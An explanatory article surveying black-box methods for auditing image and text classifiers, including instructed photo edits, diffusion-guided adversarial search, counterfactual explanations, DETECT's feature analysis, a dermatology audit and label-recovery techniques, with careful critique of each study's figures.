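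Some of these errors may again come from images that don't show the requested animal. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by also scoring prompts on how well each image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. They multiply this similarity by 0.1, so even a rise from 0 to 1 would add only 0.1 to a prompt's score. With eight images per prompt, one more misclassified image adds 0.125. A prompt that causes one more error can therefore rank higher even if its images look much less like a cat.

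### Editing a photograph by instruction

The Adversarial Scenario Attack, which Song, Go and Jung (2026) introduced in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, alters a photograph that already exists. It uses score access and at most 100 queries per photograph. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries out written instructions, and a multimodal (vision-language) model, Gemma 4 E4B, writes them. The multimodal model receives the photograph and its true label. Each round then goes as follows:

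1. The multimodal model proposes three instructions: one changes the background, one the weather or atmosphere, and one the material or colour of the object. It must not replace the object or name another class.
2. The editor applies each instruction separately to the original photograph. The classifier scores the three results, and the instruction with the lowest margin wins.
3. A greedy step tries to improve on the winner. It joins the second-best instruction to it with "and", has the editor apply both to the original, and queries the classifier. It keeps the combination only if the margin falls further, and then tries the next instruction in the same way.
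4. The multimodal model receives the scores. In the next round, it writes more specific versions of the winning instruction and avoids what the losing ones had in common. The best combination also stays in the running.

A photograph of a bicycle might have a margin of 0.8. Snow on the ground might reduce the margin to 0.5, dusk to 0.6 and rusty paint to 0.7. The greedy step first combines snow and dusk. If the margin falls to 0.2, it keeps both and adds rust.

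Whenever the margin falls below zero, the multimodal model compares the edited photograph with the original to check that the main object is still the same and that the edit is a plausible result of the instruction. If the edit passes, the search stops. Otherwise, the model adds a sentence about the problem to the history for the next round.

The first round takes five queries and later rounds six to eight. Most successful searches ended within the first three rounds:

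| Classifier | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Best success rate of four earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
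| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

The query averages leave out failed searches. If every failed search used all 100 queries, including them would make the average about 33 queries per photograph for MambaVision and about 15 for ResNet-50. The last two classifiers were also trained on adversarial examples, which evidently did not protect them against changes in scenery.

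The comparison with earlier methods is uneven because those methods change the images much less. Their results score between 0.93 and 0.98 on a similarity measure where identical images score 1, while the instructed edits score about 0.79. Replacing the whole background unsurprisingly flips more predictions than adjusting pixels slightly.

Song, Go and Jung evaluated the edits using the multimodal model's approval, similarity scores from another network, and automatic ratings of image quality, with no human judges. The same multimodal model also wrote the instructions, so it may not detect its own mistakes. The quality ratings don't measure whether the edited image still shows a bicycle.

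Edited photographs that fooled Swin also fooled each of ten other classifiers between 37% and 62% of the time. Testing the photographs on other classifiers can't tell us whether the edits exposed a weakness that the classifiers share or made the object hard for anyone to recognise.

### Reusing an instruction on other photographs

If an instruction that works on one photograph also works on others, an auditor could describe a general weakness in words. To test this, Song, Go and Jung took their instructions for 430 ImageNet classes and applied them, unchanged, to 50 other photographs from each class, 21,500 in total. The instructions found against Swin led eleven classifiers to misclassify 43.4% of the photographs on average. The average was 43.8% for those found against ConvNeXt and 41.8% for those found against Vision Mamba. Individual results ranged from 31% to 58%.

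These figures can include photographs that the classifier got wrong before the edit. Song, Go and Jung divide the number of edited photographs that the classifier misclassifies by 21,500. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly a fifth to a quarter of ImageNet's unedited validation photographs, so ordinary errors could make up a large part of the total. If a classifier was wrong on 20% of the original photographs and the edits corrected none of those errors, a reported 43% would mean that the edits caused errors on 23%. Querying the classifier once on each original photograph would show exactly how many errors the edits caused.

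A simpler version of the method, without the three edit types, the feedback or the greedy step, provides a partial baseline. Its instructions led to average rates of 31.1%, 31.3% and 26.7% for the same three source classifiers, 12 to 15 percentage points below the full method. However, if a method found no instruction for a class, all 50 photographs of that class counted as failures. The simpler version found fewer instructions, so some of the gap reflects how many classes it covered rather than how well its instructions carried over.

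The original success rates probably don't have the same problem. The dataset for that experiment has 1,000 photographs, but Song, Go and Jung report rates such as 87.22%, which are impossible with exactly 1,000. They must have used fewer for each classifier, most likely by leaving out the ones it already misclassified.

### Replacing the true label with the first prediction

An auditor has no true label to give the method, but can use the classifier's first prediction, f(x), instead. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* does something similar with faces. It uses the classifier to predict the attributes of a generated face, then tries to reverse one of them.

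If the first prediction is right, the search proceeds exactly as it would with the true label. If it is wrong, several things change. Suppose the photograph shows a husky and the classifier returns "wolf":

- With the true label, the margin is negative from the start, and the auditor has a true error without any editing. With "wolf" as the expected answer, the margin is positive, so the error goes unnoticed and the search begins.
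- The search now rewards any edit that makes "wolf" less likely. It might put the dog on a city street, get the answer "husky", and record a success, although the edit has corrected the classifier.
- The multimodal model believes that the photograph shows a wolf. It may write instructions that mention a wolf, and the editor may then draw one. The plausibility check may also use the wrong description of the animal.

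The success rate therefore becomes a flip rate, which measures how often the prediction changes. If the classifier is right on 85% of the auditor's photographs and flips are equally common among right and wrong predictions, 15% of the recorded successes start from a wrong prediction. The true share could be higher, because wrong predictions often have small margins and so flip more easily.

The reuse test also depends on labels, because it applies each instruction to photographs of the same class. An auditor who groups photographs by predicted class will put the husky among the wolves. If an instruction changes the classifier's answers for 40% of the group, some of those changes will correct mistakes the classifier had already made.

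### Queries inside a diffusion model

Other recent methods alter an image while a diffusion model is generating it. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) partly convert a photograph into noise, then use the diffusion model to restore it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, they try small random changes to the latent vector, measure how each affects the classifier's scores, and move the vector in a direction estimated from these effects. The remaining steps then clean up the image.

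With 120 queries at each of the six points, or 720 per photograph, their best version reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. Also steering the diffusion model towards the class with the second-highest score reduced it to 6.1%. This steering makes the image less natural and can add features of that class, which again raises the question of whether the object has changed. An alternative slightly adjusts the numerical form of the original prompt, which damages the image less.

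The method also starts from the true label, so it has the same substitution problem. It mostly changes fine textures, such as the surface of the ground, and no instruction describes these changes. An auditor would find them harder to explain than a change described as "in heavy fog".

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steers a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients, so it needs more than queries. In their black-box tests, Huang and Tang make images against a classifier whose gradients they have and then try them on others. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled it 97.6% of the time and nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. An auditor could do the same with a stand-in classifier, but the search would follow the stand-in's weaknesses, which the service might not share.

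Chen, Cheng and colleagues also compared score access with label-only access by adapting Latent-HSJA, the label-only search of Na and colleagues, to their diffusion model. Against ResNet-50, 360 queries with scores reduced accuracy to 20.8%, compared with 37.9% for the label-only search. With 7,200 queries, the label-only search did worse, leaving accuracy at 45.2%. The extra queries brought its images closer to the originals and to the decision boundary, and many returned to their original class when saved as ordinary image files, which round each colour value to one of 256 levels. An auditor should therefore save each image and query the classifier on the saved file before reporting a flip.

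## What do these examples show about how the classifier decides?

When a search flips a prediction, the auditor can compare two similar inputs that received different predictions. Zhao and colleagues treat the differences between such inputs as insights into how the classifier decides. But a single pair shows only that one change was enough to alter one prediction. To learn which features a classifier relies on in general, the auditor needs many pairs and some way to check that the most noticeable difference is the one that changed the prediction.

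### What one altered image shows

In the altered 5 that LeNet classifies as a "3", the vertical stroke is dimmer than in the original. The generator redraws the whole image, so other strokes may also have changed and contributed to the error. The example therefore doesn't show that LeNet recognises a 5 by its vertical stroke.

Random search makes this worse. In the earlier example of a flat boundary at a latent distance of 1, the step that first crosses the boundary is about 2.03 long, but its component towards the boundary is only about 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, its component parallel to the boundary is √(2.03² − 1²), or about 1.77. Most of the difference between the two images would then be unrelated to the flip.

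With an image editor and two more queries, the auditor can test the stroke separately:

- Dim only the vertical stroke in the generator's copy of the original. If the service returns "3", this change is enough by itself.
- Restore the vertical stroke in the altered image. If the service returns "5" again, the flip depended on the stroke.

If the service returns "5" both times, the stroke mattered, but only in combination with something else.

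These results would still apply to only one scan. To learn about 5s in general, the auditor could dim the vertical stroke in a hundred other scans that the service reads as "5", and separately dim the top bar in the same scans by the same amount. If dimming the stroke changes the label of 40 scans and dimming the bar changes the label of 38, the service probably has trouble with faint ink rather than with vertical strokes.

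Zhao and colleagues also attacked a classifier that sorts photographs into churches and towers. To change "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. The classifier changed its answer for a picture of the Eiffel Tower to "church" after the search turned a woman into a building and made the tower narrower. Narrowing occurred in both directions, so the eight published pairs don't show whether a narrow shape counts for or against "tower". If a tree has become a tower, the picture now contains a tower, so "tower" may be the right answer. The classifier was only 71.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common classes, so some of its behaviour may not follow any rule a person would recognise.

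Changes to sentences are easier to analyse because the auditor can list them exactly. One of Zhao and colleagues' entailment classifiers compared sentences with "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling". It correctly judged that "The man is walking his dog" contradicts this sentence, but wrongly judged that "The person is walking a dog" follows from it. The search had replaced "man" with "person" and "his" with "a". The auditor could query the classifier on "The person is walking his dog" and "The man is walking a dog" to find out whether one replacement was enough to change the judgement or both were needed.

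### Probing a translation service

Zhao and colleagues applied yes-or-no tests, which they call probing functions, to the output of Google Translate's English-to-German service as it stood on 15 October 2017.

One probing function tests whether the German translation contains "stehen" ("stand"). The search started from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" and found "A man and woman stand on the bench", whose translation contained "stehen". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals no fault in the service, and suggest that it could help people learn a language.

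A more useful probing function looks for missing verbs. It passes if the English sentence contains two particular verbs but the German translation contains only one of them. Here are the four published results, with Zhao and colleagues' English versions of the German:

| English sentence that the search found | Meaning of the German translation | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating. | People sitting in a living room. | eating |
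| A man walking down a street playing. | A man playing along a street. | walking |
| A man is laughing walking down the ground. | A man laughs on the floor. | walking |
| She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | She cooks for a wedding. | dressed |

This is stronger evidence of an error than an ordinary flip. A good translation should mention everything the people in the sentence are doing, so the English sentence is enough to determine which activities should appear, without a correct translation to compare against. A German speaker should still check the results. In the living-room example, the service merged the eating into the odd compound noun "Wohnzimmeressen", roughly "living-room meal", so a test for the separate word "essen" records the eating as missing.

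Zhao and colleagues conclude that Google's service "often" dropped English gerunds (verb forms ending in "-ing"). Four examples can't support a claim about frequency, because the search was designed to find failures and the paper doesn't report how many sentences it tried. The word dropped from the last sentence, "dressed", isn't a gerund. The awkward English could also have caused the omissions. Two of the original sentences joined their actions with "while", and the altered versions did not. An auditor could test this by translating a few hundred ordinary sentences with two verbs, with and without "while", and counting the missing verbs in each group.

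### Are these explanations or attacks?

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. The example comes from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020), which pairs it with an attack on the same system, in which the applicant gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does.

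Both results can come from the same calculation, which looks for the input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here d measures how far x′ is from the original input x, d′ measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired answer y, and λ sets the balance between the two distances. For this reason, some researchers have argued that adversarial examples are the same thing as counterfactuals.

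Freiesleben disagrees, and imagines a classifier that is right about every input that has a correct class. For a picture of a 3, we could still find the most similar picture that the classifier labels "9". This would be a 9 that looks rather like a 3, which is a good counterfactual. But nobody could fool this classifier, so it would have no adversarial examples. On Freiesleben's definition, an adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be classified rightly or wrongly. This is stricter than Zhao and colleagues' definition, which requires only a changed prediction.

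Freiesleben also distinguishes the two by distance, since an adversarial example only has to be fairly close to the original, but a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different prediction. Otherwise the counterfactual could include changes that didn't affect the prediction. Suppose a higher salary would have been enough to get the loan, but the bank shows the applicant an alternative in which she has a higher salary and is also a man. She would reasonably suspect discrimination, even if the classifier ignores gender. The sideways part of a random step in latent space can mislead an auditor in the same way.

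A rival view is that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ in their aims. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, points out that adversarial methods are typically designed to make imperceptible changes, often go well past the decision boundary to get a confident error, and rarely account for whether the result is realistic or whether a person could act on it. Freiesleben objects that aims vary between users and that a definition shouldn't depend on them. For example, an attacker may want realistic inputs, and an applicant may want an explanation in order to cheat.

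The closest input depends on how we measure distance, which depends on what we want to know. A bank advising applicants should treat a change of age as very large, while a regulator looking for age discrimination should treat it as small. So intentions also affect what counts as a counterfactual under Freiesleben's definition, which supports the review's position.

Freiesleben uses a third term, "alternative", for any input with a different prediction. When a search that uses only queries succeeds, the auditor can be sure only that they have found an alternative.

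Even the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer may not show why it gave that answer. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) argues that features which contribute substantially to this change must also have contributed substantially to the original classification. This is true if "contributed" means that the classifier is sensitive to the feature, but not in the everyday sense. Suppose a simple classifier measures a digit's slant and ink thickness relative to the average, adds three times the slant to the thickness, and returns "5" if the total is above 5. A scan with average slant and a thickness of 10 gets a total of 10, all of it from the thick ink. The smallest change that brings the total down to 5 reduces the slant by 1.5 and the thickness by only 0.5. An auditor who looked at this change would think that slant was the main reason for the answer, although it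 had contributed nothing.

An input may also have several equally close flips that point to different features. Thinning one stroke might turn a "5" into a "3", and extending another might turn it into a "6". Freiesleben calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and considers it an open question which explanations to show people.

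### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can learn more by changing the same feature in many images and recording the effect. Chen and colleagues do this with DETECT, the program that uses a vision-language model to tell changes to glasses from changes to eyebrows. Its images come from StyleGAN, a generator that builds each image in layers, from coarse shapes to fine texture. StyleGAN has 9,088 adjustable numbers, called channels, many of which control a single visible property such as face width or lighting.

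For a classifier that detects glasses, DETECT works as follows:

1. Generate a face and record the classifier's raw score. A positive score means "glasses", a negative one means "no glasses", and a score further from zero means more confidence.
2. Estimate how strongly each channel affects the score. Shortlist the top 15 channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top 5 in each fine layer.
3. Change one shortlisted channel by a fixed amount, in the direction that should weaken the classifier's answer. Generate the new face and get its score.
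4. If the change weakens the score by more than 40%, count the channel as influential for that face.
5. Show the vision-language model the original face, the altered face and a map of the differences, and have it judge whether the glasses changed. Repeat this for other faces, and classify the channel by majority vote.
6. Divide the number of influential channels that are relevant by the number of all influential channels.

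A feature is relevant if changing it can change the correct answer. If changing it can't change the correct answer but still has a large effect on the score, the feature is spurious. Frame style counts as spurious here, because a person who changes frames is still wearing glasses.

Chen and colleagues used 88 generated faces to compare two classifiers. They trained all of the first, a ResNet-50, to recognise facial attributes. For the second, SWAG, they kept a general-purpose image model fixed and trained only two small layers on top of it.

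| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on eyeglasses in real test photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential changes found | 548 | 524 |
| Influential changes included in the analysis | 415 | 168 |
| Of these, relevant / spurious | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
| Relevant / spurious channels | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Share of influential channels that are relevant | 65% | 41% |

The two classifiers have almost the same accuracy but seem to rely on different features. SWAG's main spurious features were broad, such as face width and light intensity, while ResNet-50's included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. Ordinary testing may not reveal this, because a classifier that responds to lighting can still do well on photographs with the usual lighting. It might do much worse in a new setting, such as a badly lit building entrance.

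The exact percentages are less reliable. Chen and colleagues included only channels that were influential for more than one face, which left out 24% of ResNet-50's influential changes and 68% of SWAG's. The relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the 94 channels included for ResNet-50 and the 60 for SWAG, so some must be counted as both. Counting individual changes instead gives relevant shares of 79% for ResNet-50 and 33% for SWAG, which keeps the ranking the same but makes the gap almost twice as large.

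A feature can also be influential without changing any answers. Suppose a face has a raw score of 10, which corresponds to a 99.995% probability of glasses. A 40% drop takes the score to 6, which still corresponds to a probability of 99.75%. The relevant share therefore doesn't measure accuracy, so SWAG's 41% doesn't mean that it is wrong 59% of the time.

### When features change together

DETECT is meant to change one feature at a time, but generators tend to change correlated features together. If people with glasses in the training photographs are usually older, the channel that adds glasses may also add wrinkles. The classifier's score could then rise because of the wrinkles, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the rise to the glasses.

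Chen and colleagues chose StyleGAN's channels because they separate features better than its other latent space, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.54 on a measure of separation. If a change clearly affects the glasses and slightly affects something nearby, such as the eyebrows, they count the change as relevant. This may make the classifier look better than it is, because DETECT would record a relevant feature even if the classifier had responded to the eyebrows.

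Heat maps of the most important pixels have a similar problem. For the glasses task, Chen and colleagues tried SpRAy, which groups such maps to find spurious features. The maps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses, which doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the presence of glasses, the style of the frames or something else in the same place.

### What DETECT costs without access to the classifier's gradients

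DETECT shortlists channels in its second step, which took about 5 seconds per face using the classifier's gradients. A black-box auditor doesn't have the gradients, so they have to change every channel slightly and query the classifier each time, which takes 9,088 queries and about 140 seconds per face. At Clarifai's price of $0.001 per query, that is about $9 per face, or $800 for 88 faces.

The black-box shortlist was also much worse. Changing the channels it selected reduced the raw score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.51 or 0.58 for two versions of the gradient method. In theory, ranking channels by the effect of small changes should give almost the same order as ranking them by gradient, so the size of the change or rounding errors may explain the difference. If so, an auditor might get better results by trying changes of several sizes.

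DETECT also needs raw scores, which services rarely provide. For a two-class classifier, the auditor can calculate the raw score from a probability p as log(p / (1 − p)), but not if the service rounds p to 1.00. A provider that recognised an auditor's queries could also answer them differently from ordinary customers' queries.

To use fewer queries, one could screen all the channels on a few faces, then test only the most promising ones on many others, with one query per change. This could miss features that matter only for certain faces, but it would show how often each shortlisted feature affects the classifier's answer.

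### What dermatologists saw in altered skin photographs

People, rather than a vision-language model, can describe the changes. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*. Two of the classifiers came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two (DeepDerm and ModelDerm) came from academic research, and the fifth was a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

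DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two collections of images. One collection contained close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and the other contained ordinary photographs. Each generator takes a photograph and a target score and produces an altered version. In training, it had to meet three requirements:

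- The altered photograph looks real to a critic network.
- The classifier gives it roughly the target score.
- The generator can recover roughly the original photograph from it.

For each original, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Comparing these two versions is safer than comparing one of them with the original. For example, if the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions will be blurred, so viewers won't mistake the blur for a sign of cancer.

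DeGrave and colleagues also changed the critic to reduce the problem of correlated features. In the method they adapted, the critic compared an altered photograph with real photographs that had received a similar score. If malignant-looking lesions often appeared next to ruler marks, that critic would reward the generator for adding marks to its malignant versions, even if the classifier didn't use them. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that the marks affected the classifier's score. The new critic compares altered photographs with real ones of every score, so it doesn't reward the generator for adding the marks.

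Two dermatologists then compared the pairs without knowing which classifier they came from or which version was supposed to look malignant. They noted which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they could see. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new ones. The study used 100 dermatoscope images and 92 ordinary photographs for all five classifiers, which made 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist needed roughly 24 hours.

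The most common difference was in how dark the lesion was, which the dermatologists noted in more than half of the pairs for every classifier. Darker lesions almost always went with "malignant", which is reassuring because they do for dermatologists too. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. Several classifiers also responded to other signs that doctors use, such as irregular pigment patterns, multiple colours and a bluish-white film over the lesion.

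Other differences were in the surrounding skin, and their effects varied between classifiers. Pinker skin moved DeepDerm towards "benign" but Scanoma towards "malignant". In dermatoscope images, hair was usually associated with "benign". In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggests that a classifier could learn a false link between hair and melanoma if its training images happened to show many melanomas on hairy skin. That link would be the opposite of the usual pattern in the dermatoscope images. DeGrave and colleagues point out that hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, so it may have some relevance.

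How often the dermatologists noted a feature doesn't directly measure how strongly it affects the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues explain that this frequency also depends on how many images the feature applies to, which changes the generator tends to make, and how easily people notice them. A subtle change in colour could have a large effect on the score and still go unreported.

### Testing what the dermatologists saw

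Colour is easy to change without a generator, so DeGrave and colleagues could check the finding about pinkness directly. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed amount in various directions and reran the classifiers. Pinker images again made DeepDerm's outputs more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest average effect was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is better evidence than the altered pairs alone, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed in each image. The results also suggest that a different camera setting could affect a diagnosis.

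DeGrave and colleagues couldn't test most of the other features this way, because no available tool could reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. This left open why darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs was associated with a "malignant" prediction for all five classifiers. The classifiers may respond to skin tone, to lighting or to both, and the pairs can't separate these because the generators may change them together. DeGrave and colleagues consider both explanations worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

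Agreement with experts didn't guarantee accuracy either. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. Some errors also seem reasonable. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have wanted a biopsy.

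### How much of this can a black-box auditor do?

The dermatology audit needed much more than the ability to query the classifiers, because training the generators required each classifier's gradients. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the two smartphone classifiers from their installation files and rebuilt them in software that could calculate gradients. The audit excluded some other well-known classifiers because their developers refused to share them. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

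Similar projects also rely on this kind of access. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes training a generator alongside a fixed classifier to study chest X-rays and photographs of eyes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model that adds signs of disease to images of healthy retinas or removes them from images of diseased ones.

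An auditor who can only query the classifier could again use a stand-in. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues do this in EMAP, where one network imitates the classifier and another learns which small changes flip the imitation's predictions. Freiesleben warns that explanations from a stand-in can be misleading, so the auditor should treat them as hypotheses to test on the real classifier.

The rest of the dermatology audit is easier to copy. The auditor of the digit service could use a latent search to make pairs of similar images, one classified as "5" and the other as "3", then shuffle them and ask people to describe the differences without telling them the predictions. If many people mention a shorter top bar in the images classified as "3", the auditor can shorten the bar in real scans and query the service again. This last step needs no generator and would work even with label-only access.

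### Finding out what unnamed labels mean

An auditor may not know what a classifier is for, for example if it returns only "0" or "1" and has no documentation. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to recover the meaning of such labels for text classifiers when they can see only the label returned for each input. They look for sentences that keep the same label when reworded, whereas an adversarial search looks for changes that flip it.

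1. Take words from WordNet, a large dictionary organised by meaning, and have a language model write a sentence for each. Query the classifier and sort the sentences by label. If a label has too few, add paraphrases, sentences about related words and examples from a collection of harmful text.
2. Convert each sentence into numbers, add random noise and convert the result back into a sentence. Find the largest amount of noise at which at least, say, 70% of the new sentences keep the original label.
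3. Select sentences that tolerate a lot of noise, are typical of their label and differ from those with other labels.
4. Have a language model suggest short descriptions of what the selected sentences have in common. A separate entailment model checks how many of the sentences support each description.

Du and colleagues tested this on five classifiers whose purposes they knew. On average, the classifiers gave the expected label to 92.24% of new sentences drawn from the area around the selected ones. This shows that the method finds areas where the classifier's answers are stable, but not that it describes those areas correctly.

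The descriptions were mixed. They were excellent for an emotion classifier, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy and "fear, danger" for fear. But for a spam filter, the method described legitimate messages as "brightness, cleanliness". For a classifier that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its rules, it described the jailbreak label as "fulfillment, prerequisites". Du and colleagues consider this less precise but still informative. However, someone who didn't already know the classifier's purpose would probably struggle to guess it from those words.

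The starting sentences also limit what the method can find. If a label means "mentions a prescription drug" and few of the sentences do, the auditor may see only a handful of odd mistakes and give the label the wrong name. The harmful text was necessary because language models are reluctant to write it.

Du and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, that had no description. Sentences labelled "0" were mostly critical, such as one about a company's nasty new policy, and those labelled "1" were mostly positive, such as one about a surprisingly delicious meal. Du and colleagues concluded that the classifier detects negative and positive sentiment.

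To check this, they compared the sentences for each label with those from the five known classifiers. The closest match for "0" was "very negative", with a similarity of 0.36, and the closest for "1" was "very positive", with 0.32. The second-closest matches scored nearly as high, with legitimate email at 0.31 for "0" and anger at 0.28 for "1", although anger is a strange match for a positive label. The example sentences make sentiment a plausible guess, but a direct test would be more convincing. An auditor could write a few hundred plainly positive and negative sentences on varied subjects and see whether the classifier separates them.

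## How can one tell whether a generated image exposes a real error?

An altered image that flips a prediction may not expose a real error, so an auditor can apply two tests. The first is whether the image is valid, meaning that a person could confidently assign it to one of the task's classes. The second is label preservation, meaning that the image still belongs to the same class as its seed, the original image. The auditor checks validity first because an image that no longer shows a recognizable digit, for example, can't belong to the same digit class as its seed.

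If the image passes both tests and the classifier was right about the seed, the new prediction is a real error. Without labels, a person has to check the seed as well as the altered image, since the new prediction may have corrected an error the classifier made on the seed.

An image that fails the second test can still expose an error. For example, if a 5 becomes a clear 3 and the service returns "8", anyone who reads the altered image can see the mistake without the seed. Label preservation matters when the expected answer comes from the seed and nobody reads every image. It also matters for interpretation, because if both images show a 5 and the service labels them differently, its output depends on something that should not affect it.

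Neither test measures realism. Riccio and Tonella point out that people might still recognise a digitally altered dog as an animal even if it looks very unrealistic. A 5 on a speckled grey background is valid, although no scanner would produce it. A realistic scan can be invalid, for example if somebody wrote the letter B in the box. Realism does affect how likely an error is to occur in practice.

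### Why a small change can alter the class

Tramèr and colleagues showed that skipping the second test is unsafe even for digits, and even when the altered image is very close to its seed. They wrote a program that looks for the smallest change that would make people put an image in a different class. Given an 8, it slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits to find the one that overlaps best with the 8, such as a 3. It then groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters onto the 8. Removing the left side of the loops might be enough to turn the 8 into a 3.

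Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. When the program could change only a few pixels, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit different from the original for 55 of the 100 altered images. The successful changes affected an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. The people weren't careless, since everyone who saw the image gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered images.

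Tramèr and colleagues also tried changing every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The program changed the digit that people saw in 37% of images. One of the researchers then altered 50 images by hand within the same limit and changed the digit in 88% of them.

These images exposed errors in a classifier whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test images, no change within the 0.4 limit could alter its correct answer. The proof was sound, but it assumed that such changes would not alter the image's true label either. On the handmade images, the classifier's answers differed from people's 88% of the time. On the program's 100 images, its answers matched the seeds' labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. Taking the expected answer from the seed can therefore hide real errors as well as report false ones.

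In photographs, too, the distance between pixel values can be a poor measure of how much an image has visibly changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one copy of a photograph and added random noise to another. The two changes were equally large in straight-line distance between pixel values, but the noise was barely visible.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose we had a distance that always placed two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. We could then classify every scan correctly by taking one labelled example of each digit and choosing the digit whose example is closest to the scan. The argument covers any measure of distance between inputs, including latent distance. An auditor can use a small Δz to decide which images to check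 first, but still has to check them.

Close similarity to the starting image doesn't guarantee that an altered image is valid either. Reviewers accepted only 11 of the 25 digits from Merabishvili and colleagues, although all 25 had passed an automatic screening. The screening required the classifier to be confident about the starting image and the altered image to score at least 0.95 for structural similarity to it. A likely reason for the rejections is that some starting images were already poor, so altered images that closely resembled them were poor too.

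### How two validators work

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have built validators, programs that accept or reject generated images automatically. Two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a set of normal distributions, one for each number in a short latent vector. Its decoder reconstructs the image from a vector sampled from those distributions. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images accurately while keeping the distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

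An autoencoder trained only on digits usually copies a new digit well and a photograph of a shoe badly. A validator therefore uses a good copy as a sign that the image resembles the training data. The two validators use different criteria for whether a copy is good enough.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduces DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation). DAIV's decoder gives a mean and a spread for each pixel. DAIV combines the spread with the copying error into a fidelity score, which is higher for better copies. To set a threshold for this score, the tester needs an anomaly set of images that are definitely invalid but have the same format as the valid ones. For MNIST, the anomaly set is Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

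DAIV scores both collections, tries many thresholds, and keeps the one with the highest F-measure. The F-measure combines precision (the share of accepted images that are digits) with recall (the share of digits that it accepts):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 digits and 100 pictures of clothes. A strict threshold that accepts 95 digits and 5 pictures of clothes has 95% precision and recall, so F is 0.95. A looser one that accepts 99 digits and 20 pictures of clothes has 99% recall but only 83% precision, so F falls to 0.90. DAIV would choose the strict threshold. However, an auditor needs to separate digits from failed digits, and the threshold is designed only to separate digits from clothes.

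SelfOracle, which its developers first used to detect unusual scenes for self-driving cars, needs no anomaly set. It measures the copying error on each training image and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed bell-like curve, to those errors. The tester chooses what percentage of ordinary images to reject by mistake, and SelfOracle sets the threshold so that this percentage of the curve lies above it. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%. If the curve fits well, this would reject about one of the auditor's 10,000 scans.

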